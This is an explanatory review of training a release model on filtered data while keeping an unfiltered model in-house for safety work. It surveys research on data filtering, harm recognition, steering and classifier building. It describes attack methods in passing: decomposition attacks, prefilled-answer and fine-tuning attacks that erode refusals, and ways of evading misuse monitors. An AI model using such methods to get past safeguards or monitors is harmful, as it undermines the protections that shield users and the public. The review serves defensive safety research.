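# Releasing a model trained on filtered data while keeping an unfiltered model for safety work

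## What is the two-tier strategy, and what problem does it answer?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web. Some of that text is toxic, such as racist essays and threats, and some could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Many developers remove part of this material before training. The two-tier strategy is a proposal to release the model trained on the filtered text and keep a second model, trained with the harmful material included, in-house for safety work.

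The strategy includes a second, unfiltered model because text that teaches a model to do harm may also teach it to recognise harm. Wu (2021), in *Filtering vs finetuning*, described this problem for racist text. If a developer deletes racist documents so that the model never learns to write them, the model may still be able to write an essay defending a racist thesis by generalising from other essays and similar statements. The developer could instead keep the documents, let the model learn what racism is, and then train it to argue back. Wu leaned towards keeping them, much as parents might teach a child about racism rather than shelter the child from it, and expected filtering to work less well as models got better at generalising. Wu also granted that keeping the documents is harder, because the later training requires good examples and difficult decisions about how the model should behave.

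The two-tier strategy tries to avoid the choice. The released model never sees the harmful text, and a model that outsiders cannot reach does.

The dilemma is probably weaker for weapons knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text without documents related to biological threats. They suspect that a model sometimes needs harmful text to resist a propensity, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, but not to resist using precise knowledge, which it learns from a small subset of documents. This is speculation, but it is reason enough to consider toxic language separately from dangerous capabilities in biology, chemistry and hacking.

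### How developers train, filter and release models

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Mid-training, or annealing, is a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, pretrained on 500 billion tokens and annealed on 50 billion. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training uses example answers and reinforcement learning to turn the base model into an assistant. The model also learns to refuse requests at this stage. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

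Data filtering means removing chosen material from the training data. The pipeline in *Deep Ignorance* has two steps. A keyword search first passes every document with fewer than two terms from a blocklist, about 92% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then scores the rest and drops those above a set threshold. A stricter variant skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more blocklisted terms. In *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Anthropic (2025) also used a classifier to find harmful information, then pretrained models from scratch on what was left.

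In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They either left the flagged tokens in the text without training the model to predict them, or replaced them with a placeholder. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Only around 23% of their documents contained no medical tokens, so a filter that removes whole documents would have to discard a lot of harmless text or leave in many medical passages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists other difficulties with filtering, including high costs, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality. It adds that filtering seems to limit broad domains of knowledge better than narrow behaviours.

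A developer can release a model in two ways. A hosted model runs on servers belonging to the developer or another provider, who can check its inputs and outputs. With an open-weight model, anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and then run or modify the model.

A safety classifier, or guard model, usually does the checking. It is a separate model that labels prompts or answers as harmful or acceptable. A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input instead of its text. Most closed models come with some built-in filtering of this kind, as *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) points out, while developers who build on open models more often have to put their own together. Anyone who downloads an open model can also leave the classifier out, a weakness that *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain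 Chatbots* described in 2020. Protection then depends on the model's tamper resistance, meaning how much further training it takes to restore an ability that the developer kept out or removed.

An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A helpful-only model follows instructions but has no training to refuse, so testers can use it to see what a model can do when refusals don't interfere. It differs from an unfiltered model because refusal comes from post-training, while filtering mostly concerns the earlier stages. A helpful-only version of a filtered model will answer a question about virology but lacks the knowledge that was filtered out, whereas an unfiltered model may have learned the answer and still refuse to give it.

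### How the two models fit together

The strategy starts from one corpus and produces two models with different jobs:

1. The developer collects the full corpus and runs a filter over it.
2. The filtered corpus goes into the release model, the one that outsiders use, either as a hosted service or as downloadable weights.
3. The full corpus goes into the safeguard model, which stays in-house. A developer can also start this model on filtered text and add the harmful text later.
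4. The safeguard model helps to produce classifiers, evaluations and red-team data. It can act as a classifier itself or label examples for a smaller one, write and grade test questions, and generate attacks and harmful answers.
5. The developer applies these products to the release model. Classifiers check its traffic, evaluations inform the decision to release it, and red-team data goes into its post-training.

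An unfiltered model can also help filter the data in step 1, for instance by scoring how likely a hateful phrase is to follow each document.

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The user could be a student or someone who wants to modify a virus so that it escapes the immune system. Wybitul's concern is the "decomposition attack", in which an attacker splits a clearly harmful request into a series of ordinary-looking questions. The extra knowledge might help here, because a classifier with knowledge of virology has a better chance of detecting the harmful request behind the questions. But that knowledge does not reveal who is asking, and Wybitul argues that in such grey areas the user's identity and purpose decide whether an answer is harmful.

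Wybitul also observes that classifiers are sometimes less capable than the model they guard, because they have to be fast, and that attackers can exploit this gap. The two-tier strategy could reverse the gap in the filtered subjects, where the safeguard model knows more than the release model. This advantage may shrink if the developer then trains a smaller model on the safeguard model's outputs (distillation) to get a classifier small enough to run on every request.

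### What has to be true for the strategy to work

The case for a second model rests on five assumptions.

1. **Filtering removes dangerous ability.** If the release model can still do what the filter was meant to prevent, the developer has paid for filtering and kept the risk. Even a successful filter only covers what the model has learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.
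2. **Filtering also weakens harm recognition.** If it does not, the release model can supply its own safeguards. For toxic text there is evidence of such a loss, whereas Rathi and Radford's models learned to refuse medical questions better after one form of token filtering than without any.
3. **The safeguard model makes better safeguards.** The comparison here should include more than the filtered model. A developer might do as well with an existing unfiltered model from somewhere else.
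4. **Those safeguards work on the release model.** A classifier that reads text can be placed in front of any model. A probe depends on the activations of the model it was built for, and an attack that succeeds against one model may fail against another.
5. **The second model is affordable.** This depends largely on how much of the training the two models can share.

The first two assumptions may hold in different domains. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about propensities and knowledge, filtering keeps out weapons knowledge well, but a model may not need that knowledge to refuse. It is more plausible that a filtered model would fail to recognise toxic language, but filtering is a weaker way to prevent a model from producing it. The strategy is most attractive where both assumptions hold, and it is not obvious that they both do in either domain.

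### Three ways to build the pair

The most direct version is to train two separate models, one on the filtered corpus and one on the full corpus. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call separately trained models a "gold standard" because it is hard to get a model to use text it never saw. They also consider the approach too expensive at the largest scale, and Wybitul calls it impractical. Both are considering a provider with many groups of users, each with its own permissions, which Wybitul says could require dozens of models. A developer who wants one release model and one safeguard model needs only two, so the objection is somewhat weaker.

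In the second version, called branching, the developer trains a base model on filtered text, then continues training a copy on the text that the filter removed. Roland and colleagues mix ordinary text into this later stage, which is known as rehearsal. The developer can update all the copy's parameters, or freeze the base and train a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Starting with the filtered model matters because if a finished model is instead made to unlearn something, fine-tuning on a few examples can quickly bring the knowledge back.

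Rathi and Radford give a reason to think branching is practical, which is that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training. In their experiments, starting the filter 40% of the way through made it around ten times less effective. They conclude that a developer could train the missing content back in fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find it quite expensive. Both would be doing the same kind of training, so the developer's advantage is in resources. The argument is also incomplete for safety work, because a branched safeguard model is trained on harmful text only late in the process. Restoring its knowledge of a subject does not prove that it recognises harm as well as a model trained on such text from the start.

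The third version is a single model with removable parts. Roland and colleagues built one with a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). An ordinary language model consists of many layers, each with a block that does part of the processing. GRAM keeps this core block and adds a small module for every sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged block is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

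where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the input, $E_1$ is the core block, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is a switch set to 1 or 0. The core is always on.

Every batch of virology papers updates the virology module, which is switched on, but only some of these batches also update the shared parameters (half of them, on average, in the main experiment). Ordinary text always updates the shared parameters, and a random module is occasionally switched on so that the shared parameters learn to work with or without it. After training, the developer can switch the virology module off for the public and leave it on in-house. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the module, because a user could switch it back on.

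Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With a module removed, the model did about as badly on that module's subject as a model trained on filtered data. When half the training data had no labels, GRAM removed the subjects more thoroughly than filtering did. An unfiltered model would need 60% of its training to match the GRAM model's performance on the removed subjects, and 85% to match the filtered model's. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method that confines a subject to designated parameters. The method outperformed filtering at removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia when some labels were wrong.

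The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters, and nobody yet knows whether the separation survives post-training. This gap is serious for the two-tier strategy because a release model needs post-training before the public can use it as an assistant.

### Safety work or vetted users

Most published proposals for a filtered and an unfiltered model are meant to offer the more knowledgeable model to selected customers, rather than to support safety work. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* (Greenblatt and Shlegeris, 2024) is an early and detailed example. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would remove biology data, particularly synthetic biology and virology, from the main model's training corpus. They would then fine-tune the same base model on the excluded data and offer the result as a separate service, with passport checks, higher prices, automated monitoring and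 human review of the most suspicious requests.

Their monitoring does not have to be very reliable. Suppose an attacker needs 100 requests and the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or about 99.4%, and one is enough to ban the user and call the police. This calculation treats the requests as independent, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris acknowledge that it fails if an attacker finds a trick that fools the monitors every time. They also doubt that a developer could keep hacking ability out of its main model, so they propose no separate service for it, and they say that their approach does not help with open-source models.

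Wybitul's proposal also concerns verified users. Rathi and Radford suggest in one sentence that developers of closed models could give the public a filtered version and offer a fully capable one through "trusted release".

A brief search found no explicit proposal to keep the unfiltered model purely for safety work, so it is less clear who first suggested the idea. A developer could use the model both for safety work and for vetted customers, but the two uses carry different risks. A model for vetted customers has to be safe enough to answer outsiders' questions, and a customer who passes the vetting can still misuse it. A model for safety work only has to serve the developer's own staff, so the main dangers are theft of its weights and misuse by insiders. It also earns no money from customers, so the safeguards it helps produce have to justify its cost.

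## Does training on filtered data make a model worse at recognising harm?

A developer needs a separate unfiltered model for safety work only if filtering has made the released model worse at that work. For toxic language, there is good evidence of some damage, but it is small unless the filter is very strict. The evidence on dangerous subjects is different. The models that Rathi and Radford trained without medical text could tell medicine from other subjects almost as well as an unfiltered model, but some had trouble telling one branch of medicine from another.

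Researchers have measured recognition in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. Some fine-tune the model into a classifier and test how well it separates harmful text from harmless text. Some train a probe on the model's activations, which shows whether the model represents the difference even if it never acts on it. Others only check whether the model refuses harmful requests. Refusal rates are the weakest evidence, because a model may recognise a harmful request and still comply. Classifier scores are the most relevant, because a classifier is one of the main things a developer would build from a safeguard model.

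### Toxicity filters and toxicity detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. They drew the text from two public corpora, C4 and the Pile. C4 consists of web pages, while the Pile also includes books, code and academic papers. To filter by toxicity, they scored each document with the Perspective API, which Jigsaw trained on comments from online forums. The API estimates, from 0 to 1, how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning profane, insulting, threatening or hostile to a group.

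Longpre and colleagues removed every document with a toxicity score above a threshold, and tried five thresholds from 0.95 (lenient) to 0.3 (strict). They also tried a cruder filter that removed any document containing a word from a list of obscenities. An "inverse" filter removed the least toxic documents, those with scores below 0.06, which left a more toxic corpus.

To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on three labelled datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive stereotypes, Toxigen covers subtle hostility towards minorities, and DynaHate contains hate speech that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one, so 50% is guessing. They also measured how often each model, without fine-tuning, wrote something toxic in response to a prompt. These are the results for C4, relative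 to the model trained on all of it:

| Filter | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (removes scores below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Removes scores above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0 |
| Removes scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Removes scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Removes scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
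| Removes scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Stricter filters made the models worse at recognising toxicity, but they reduced toxic generation much more. At a threshold of 0.5, toxic generation fell by more than a third and identification by less than 2%. The loss in identification only became large at 0.3, and most of it came from DynaHate. The score on that dataset's fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the Toxigen score only fell from 91.1 to 90.2. Filtering the Pile at 0.3 caused a smaller loss in identification, of 2.7%.

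The loss of training data does not explain the decline. When Longpre and colleagues filtered C4 for quality instead of toxicity, they removed more than half of the text, yet identification improved by 1.8%. Dropping the Pile's books, which make up only 7% of the corpus but are among its most toxic parts, lowered identification by 1.3%. The decline remained even though every model was fine-tuned on the detection task for 10,000 steps before the test. This matters for the two-tier strategy because a developer who wanted to turn a filtered release model into a toxicity classifier would fine-tune it in much the same way.

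The small differences are less reliable. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of scores for a model trained on unfiltered C4, and on Social Bias Frames the two scores are 91.2 and 93.1. The inverse-filtered model scored 93.2, which is 2.0 points above one and 0.1 above the other. Averaged over all the test sets, the two unfiltered results are almost equal, so the averages in the table are more reliable than any single score.

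Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters to anyone who wants a model for detecting toxicity. Under the two-tier strategy, the developer would therefore train the safeguard model on a higher share of toxic text than the web contains, rather than only restoring the text removed from the release model's corpus. The expected gain over a moderately filtered model would then be about 3%. That could be worthwhile for a service that checks millions of messages, but it is not a large gain for a second pretraining run.

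### The rival view: train on toxic text, then correct the model

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, accept that filtering weakens recognition, but argue that developers may do best to leave toxic text in the training data of the models they release. Developers correct a base model's behaviour before releasing it, so what matters is how toxic the model is afterwards, and the correction should work better if the model has a clearer internal representation of toxicity. If they are right, the two-tier strategy would be unnecessary.

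The argument depends on how a model stores concepts. Many concepts, or features, seem to correspond to directions in the space of the model's activations. A model has more features than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_{i} = \max_{j \neq i} \left| v_i \cdot v_j \right|$$

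Here $v_i$ is a vector of length 1 in the direction of feature $i$. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and an entanglement of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another feature's direction. If a model's direction for toxicity overlapped with its direction for religion, pushing the model away from toxicity would also change how it writes about religion. With a less entangled representation, a developer can suppress toxicity while doing less damage to everything else.

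Li, Chen and colleagues first tested whether rare features are more entangled. They trained a tiny four-dimensional model on artificial sequences containing twelve features, and varied how much data some of them had. With twelve features in four dimensions, the average entanglement cannot fall below 0.43. Well-represented features had an entanglement of around 0.8, while rare features started higher and approached that level as their share of the data grew.

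They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Each version saw the same amount of C4, treated here as clean text, plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. With 25% toxic data, probes on the model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) were on average about one percentage point more accurate at detecting toxicity than with none. This difference is small, but the number of highly accurate heads also grew, which matters because the correction method uses only the best ones.

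That method is inference-time intervention, a form of steering. It finds the direction that separates toxic from harmless text in selected attention heads (30 in this case) and shifts their activations away from toxicity as the model generates text. A stronger shift removes more toxicity but also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The table shows the average toxicity, from 0 to 100, of the model's output on two sets of prompts, and the model's loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

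| Training data | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

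Without steering, the model trained on toxic data was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was less toxic on Toxigen than the clean model with strong steering, and its loss was much lower. The advantage was smaller on Real Toxicity Prompts, where the weakly steered toxic-data model was about as toxic as the clean model with medium steering and had a slightly lower loss. Comparing the two models at the same steering strength exaggerates the benefit, because medium and strong steering damaged the toxic-data model more.

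Few developers rely on steering alone, so the results for ordinary post-training matter more. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers hardly benefited from toxic data. With 10% toxic data in pretraining, toxicity on Toxigen fell from 39.3 to 37.6. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, benefited much more. Toxicity fell from 38.9 to 27.5 on Toxigen and from 29.7 to 13.0 on Real Toxicity Prompts. The benefit levelled off at 10% to 15% toxic data and then began to reverse. Li, Chen and colleagues say developers should experiment to find the right share for their own models.

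The researchers also attacked the models with an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. Strong steering cut the success rate to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the toxic-data model, a difference of only 15 of the 200 prompts.

This is a serious alternative to the two-tier strategy for a hosted model, because the developer controls the correction and can leave it switched on. It is weaker for open-weight models, because a user who downloads the weights can omit the steering or train the correction away, leaving a model more toxic than one trained on clean text. The argument is also harder to apply to weapons knowledge. An insult only does harm if the model writes it, so suppressing the behaviour mostly solves the problem, but instructions for making a pathogen remain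 in the model's parameters for anyone who can undo the suppression.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

Developers can rewrite harmful text before training on it, instead of deleting it or leaving it as it is. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for safety and had an AI model rewrite moderately harmful ones to explain the harm. In one example, the caption of a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. The worst documents became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then articles of "moral education" about why such requests are wrong.

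Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material and gave them all the same kind of safety training. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. The problems are harmless, but this sort of fine-tuning often erodes a model's refusals. Afterwards they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
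|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 23.0% |

The model trained only on the safest documents did worse than the unfiltered one. Maini and colleagues say this is because a model that never sees unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Before the maths training, even the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. The failures after the maths training could mean that the filtered model was worse at recognising harm, or that it recognised harm just as well but its refusals were easier to erase.

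Their other method was to label harmful text by inserting a warning token at random places in it, so that the model learned to predict the token near such text. While the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam looks one token ahead and discards the half of the candidate continuations where the warning is most likely. Combined with the rewritten data, this reduced the success rate to 8.3%. Adding the warning tokens only during later fine-tuning left it at around 30%.

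*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors, varied when the altered text first appeared. Some models were trained on it from the start, some only after 20% or 60% of pretraining, and some were trained only on safe text throughout. With ordinary text generation, the base models trained only on safe text were the least safe, and those given the altered text after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. However, the earlier the altered text appeared, the better a probe could separate safe from harmful documents.

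If early exposure to harmful text gives a model a clearer representation of harm, branching has a disadvantage as a way to build a safeguard model, because a branched model sees such text only late in training. The probe result is only weak evidence for this, because Sam and colleagues used rewritten text, refusals and warning tokens rather than raw harmful documents.

Rewriting did less well when other researchers tested it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released. It refused almost all direct harmful requests, but often complied when an attacker wrote the beginning of a compliant answer for it. After the model was fine-tuned on harmful examples, attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time, and more than 60% of the time even with SafeBeam.

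Li, Tang and colleagues also built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, in which the only harmful questions asked which drug would cause a given injury. An attack that supplied the start of the answer succeeded 30.6% of the time when they removed the harmful statements from the training data, and 43.0% of the time when they rewrote those statements as warnings. This is the reverse of the result in *Safety Pretraining*, presumably because a warning that a drug causes heart failure still reveals that it does. Rewriting may therefore suit toxic language, where the aim is to change the model's attitude to the text, but be a poor choice for weapons knowledge, where the facts themselves are dangerous.

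Labels look more promising as a way to improve recognition. Li, Tang and colleagues used a small guard model to classify each passage of about a hundred words in the pretraining data, and inserted the label ("Safe" or "Unsafe", with a category) after the passage. A model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on these labels in both pretraining and post-training detected 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for one trained on them only in post-training. Slightly fewer of the responses it labelled unsafe were actually unsafe, 94.9% compared with 97.8%. The pretraining text came from educational web pages that other researchers had already filtered, so the model improved without a large supply of toxic text.

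An earlier form of labelling had mixed results. In the comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues, two methods that attach toxicity labels to pretraining text roughly halved toxicity on Toxigen but hardly changed it on Real Toxicity Prompts. The guard model in *Beyond Safe Data* could provide labels only because its developers had trained it to recognise harmful text. Labelling therefore still requires a model that can recognise harm, though this example suggests that a small, existing one might be enough.

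*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) extends the argument to text about AI systems. Models trained on examples of AIs making good decisions in high-stakes scenarios behaved better than models whose training data contained almost no high-stakes scenarios involving AIs. The proposed explanation draws on the toxicity research, but the comparison measured how the models tended to act, which gives little evidence about whether the filtered model could recognise bad behaviour in others.

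### Filtering out a whole subject

In all of these experiments, the text was unwanted mostly because of its tone, intent or attitude. Rathi and Radford instead filtered out medical knowledge, then tested whether the filtered models could still recognise it. They trained a linear probe on each model to label individual tokens as medical or not. The probes on filtered models were only slightly worse than the probe on an unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew.

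To test refusals, they then trained chat models with 1.8 billion parameters to refuse questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of common health queries, and to answer general requests from the Alpaca dataset. A model that learned the right rule would refuse new health questions and answer everything else. They repeated the training with three random seeds.

The result depended on the type of filter:

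- **Token removal** (the placeholder method) made the model refuse health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. It did not noticeably increase refusals of general requests.
- **Loss masking** (leaving medical tokens visible but untrained) led to slightly fewer refusals of health questions than no filtering.
- **Document filtering** led to a model that refused general requests almost as often as health questions.

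One form of filtering made refusal training easier, but document filtering did not. This matters because most published work on dangerous knowledge, including that of O'Brien and colleagues, filters whole documents. However, the document-filtered model may have had more trouble writing refusals than recognising medicine. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to produce a single refusal marker instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused general requests and was only a little worse than the unfiltered model on health questions.

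The last test required a finer distinction. Rathi and Radford trained probes on small, 61-million-parameter models to tell neurology research papers from infectious disease papers. Probes were much less accurate on models trained with token filtering than on the unfiltered model. Document filtering reduced accuracy less, perhaps because it left some medical passages in the training data. In these experiments, the filter that worked best for blanket refusal was among the worst for telling medical topics apart.

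### Why toxicity and medicine give different results

Rathi and Radford argue that their results do not contradict the research on toxicity, because the two tasks are different. A model trained without medical text has learned almost nothing about words such as "thrombus" or "catheter", so it can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar material. Toxic text is much harder to recognise because its words are familiar. A racist essay uses words that also appear in history books and news reports, and what makes it racist is how the writer combines them. A model that has rarely seen this combination has to work out from context that the words are harmful.

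This explanation also fits the neurology result, because a model cannot use unfamiliarity to distinguish two subjects when both are unfamiliar. But it is still a hypothesis, and the main evidence for it is a single comparison between two medical fields in very small models. The explanation also does not fully account for why loss masking and token removal affected refusals differently.

If the hypothesis is right, how well the release model can refuse depends partly on the quality of the filter. The refusal experiment included no harmless medical questions, so it could not show whether a filtered model can tell dangerous questions from harmless ones in the same field. A developer filtering biology data would want the model to explain how vaccines work but refuse to help make a virus spread more easily. A precise filter would remove only text about making viruses spread, so unfamiliarity would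 be a useful sign that a request is dangerous. A broad filter would also remove text about how vaccines work, and the model would then probably refuse both requests or neither.

Hacking probably resembles toxicity more than medicine. Malicious code uses the same commands and libraries as ordinary software, and an instruction to scan a network can come from an attacker or the person who maintains it. A filter could remove exploit code, but the model would still learn most of its components from ordinary software. Chemistry may be somewhere in between, with some distinctive compounds and many routine procedures. None of the experiments here tested either field, so these comparisons are extrapolated from the explanation.

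### Where a filtered model still needs help

Failing to recognise harm also matters less after knowledge filtering than after toxicity filtering. If a model trained without medical text fails to refuse a medical question, its answer will usually be wrong. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made answers to health questions around ten times less likely to be correct. A toxicity-filtered model that misses a hateful request can still comply, because even the strictest filter in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* cut toxic generation by only about half. For a knowledge-filtered model, recognising harm matters mainly when the prompt already contains the dangerous information.

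The case for a safeguard model is therefore strongest for detecting toxic language and for making fine distinctions within a dangerous field. Monitoring a chatbot for biological misuse, for example, requires separating routine virology from work on making viruses more dangerous, and a filtered model is poorly suited to this. The release model can probably refuse a whole subject without help, provided that the developer filters the training data by token or checks carefully that the model does not also refuse harmless requests.

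Even for toxicity, the need for unfiltered data may shrink as models grow. The largest model in any of these experiments had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models. Li, Tang and colleagues compared models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Those that learned to classify harm only in post-training improved quickly with size, although they never caught up with those that had seen safety verdicts in pretraining. Larger models may be able to learn what toxicity is from the limited examples in post-training. If so, the losses that Longpre and colleagues measured would overstate the problem for a current model.

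A developer can test whether filtering has made a model worse at recognising harm before paying to train a second, unfiltered model. The test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* only requires fine-tuning on labelled examples, which costs very little compared with pretraining. Running it on the filtered release model and on an existing unfiltered model would show how much better the unfiltered model recognises harm. For a dangerous subject, the test should include harmless questions from the same field, since a filtered model is most likely to get those wrong.

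## What can an unfiltered in-house model do for safety work?

Researchers have used language models for each of the jobs that the two-tier strategy gives to a safeguard model, from building classifiers to filtering the release model's data, with some impressive results. But many of those models were helpful-only, and they were useful because they did not refuse. A developer can make a helpful-only version of a filtered model too, so these results support the two-tier strategy less than they may seem to.

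### A starting point for classifiers

The most direct use is to fine-tune the safeguard model into a classifier. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) did something similar in *HateBERT*. They took BERT, a general-purpose language model that learns by predicting hidden words in a sentence, and continued its pretraining on 1.48 million posts from communities that Reddit had banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. The training took 18 days on one graphics processor.

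Only about one in six of the posts used to train BERT further into HateBERT contained a strongly offensive word, but the extra training still changed the model a lot. When each model filled in the last word of "Women are ...", BERT's top three suggestions were "excluded", "encouraged" and "included", while HateBERT's top three were all insults.

They then fine-tuned both models on three sets of labelled tweets. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of abusive posts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged posts that are abusive. Each score is an average over five runs and over the abusive and non-abusive classes.

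| Dataset | What it labels | BERT | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2019 | Any offensive language, including swearing | 80.3 | 80.9 |
| AbusEval | Insults aimed at a person or group | 72.7 | 76.5 |
| HatEval | Hate speech against migrants and women | 48.0 | 51.6 |

The gain on OffensEval is no larger than the variation between runs. The gains on the other two datasets are useful but modest, at almost four points each. The best system in the original HatEval competition scored 65.1, so on that dataset other design choices mattered more than pretraining on abusive text.

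Caselli and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on one dataset and tested them on another. HateBERT beat BERT in four of the six combinations, by 0.2 to 2.4 points. After fine-tuning on HatEval, which has the narrowest definition of abuse, HateBERT scored about three points lower than BERT on each of the other two datasets. Training on the abusive posts evidently did not give the model a concept of abuse that it could apply under any definition.

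Some of HateBERT's advantage may come from training on informal language, which Reddit posts and tweets share. Caselli and colleagues say the extra training moved the model towards social media language as well as hostility. They compared HateBERT only with plain BERT, not with a version trained on ordinary Reddit posts, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

HateBERT is still encouraging for branching, because the later training took little compute and produced a somewhat better classifier. Its gains are about as large as the differences in toxicity identification that Longpre and colleagues found between filtered and unfiltered models.

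### Writing toxic examples

Classifiers need labelled examples of what they should catch. A keyword search easily finds slurs but not subtle hostility. In collections of real posts, most mentions of some minority groups are hostile, so a classifier trained on these posts may learn to flag any mention of those groups.

In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tried to solve both problems by having a language model write the examples. They used OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 to produce 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half intended to be toxic and half harmless. About 98% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs.

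The researchers began with a few human-written sentences about each group. The toxic ones came from hate forums and Reddit, and many of the harmless ones came from blogs and news articles. GPT-3 received a handful of these sentences and wrote another in the same style. The researchers read the output, added the best sentences to their examples and repeated the process.

For a harder subset of about 14,000 statements, they used a toxicity classifier to influence GPT-3's choice of words. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of HateBERT. Their method, ALICE, scores each possible next word as follows:

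$$\log p(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i}) \propto \lambda_L \log p_{\text{LM}}(w_{i+1}\mid w_{0:i}) + \lambda_C \log p_{\text{CLF}}(w_{0:i+1})$$

The first term measures how likely GPT-3 is to write the word $w_{i+1}$ after the text so far. The second measures how strongly the classifier would then assign the text to a chosen class. Both weights, $\lambda_L$ and $\lambda_C$, were 0.5. If the prompt contains toxic examples and the chosen class is "harmless", the method favours hostile statements that the classifier misses. Using harmless examples and choosing the "toxic" class instead produces harmless statements that the classifier wrongly flags.

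Hartvigsen and colleagues then fine-tuned two existing toxicity classifiers on the new data and tested them on human-written text. The scores are again the probability that a classifier ranks a toxic text above a harmless one. HateBERT improved from 60% to 71% on Social Bias Frames and from 47% to 66% on DynaHate. The other classifier, a version of the language model RoBERTa, improved by 5 to 9 points on the three human-written datasets.

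These results show that model-written text can help, but not that it is as good as human text. The trained classifiers were compared only with the same classifiers before the extra training, rather than with ones trained on an equal number of new human-written posts. HateBERT also improved much more on GPT-3's statements, from 57% to 96%, so it may have learned some habits of GPT-3's writing along with the signs of hostility. Human readers rarely noticed such habits, since a majority of annotators thought a person had written 90.5% of the statements in a sample.

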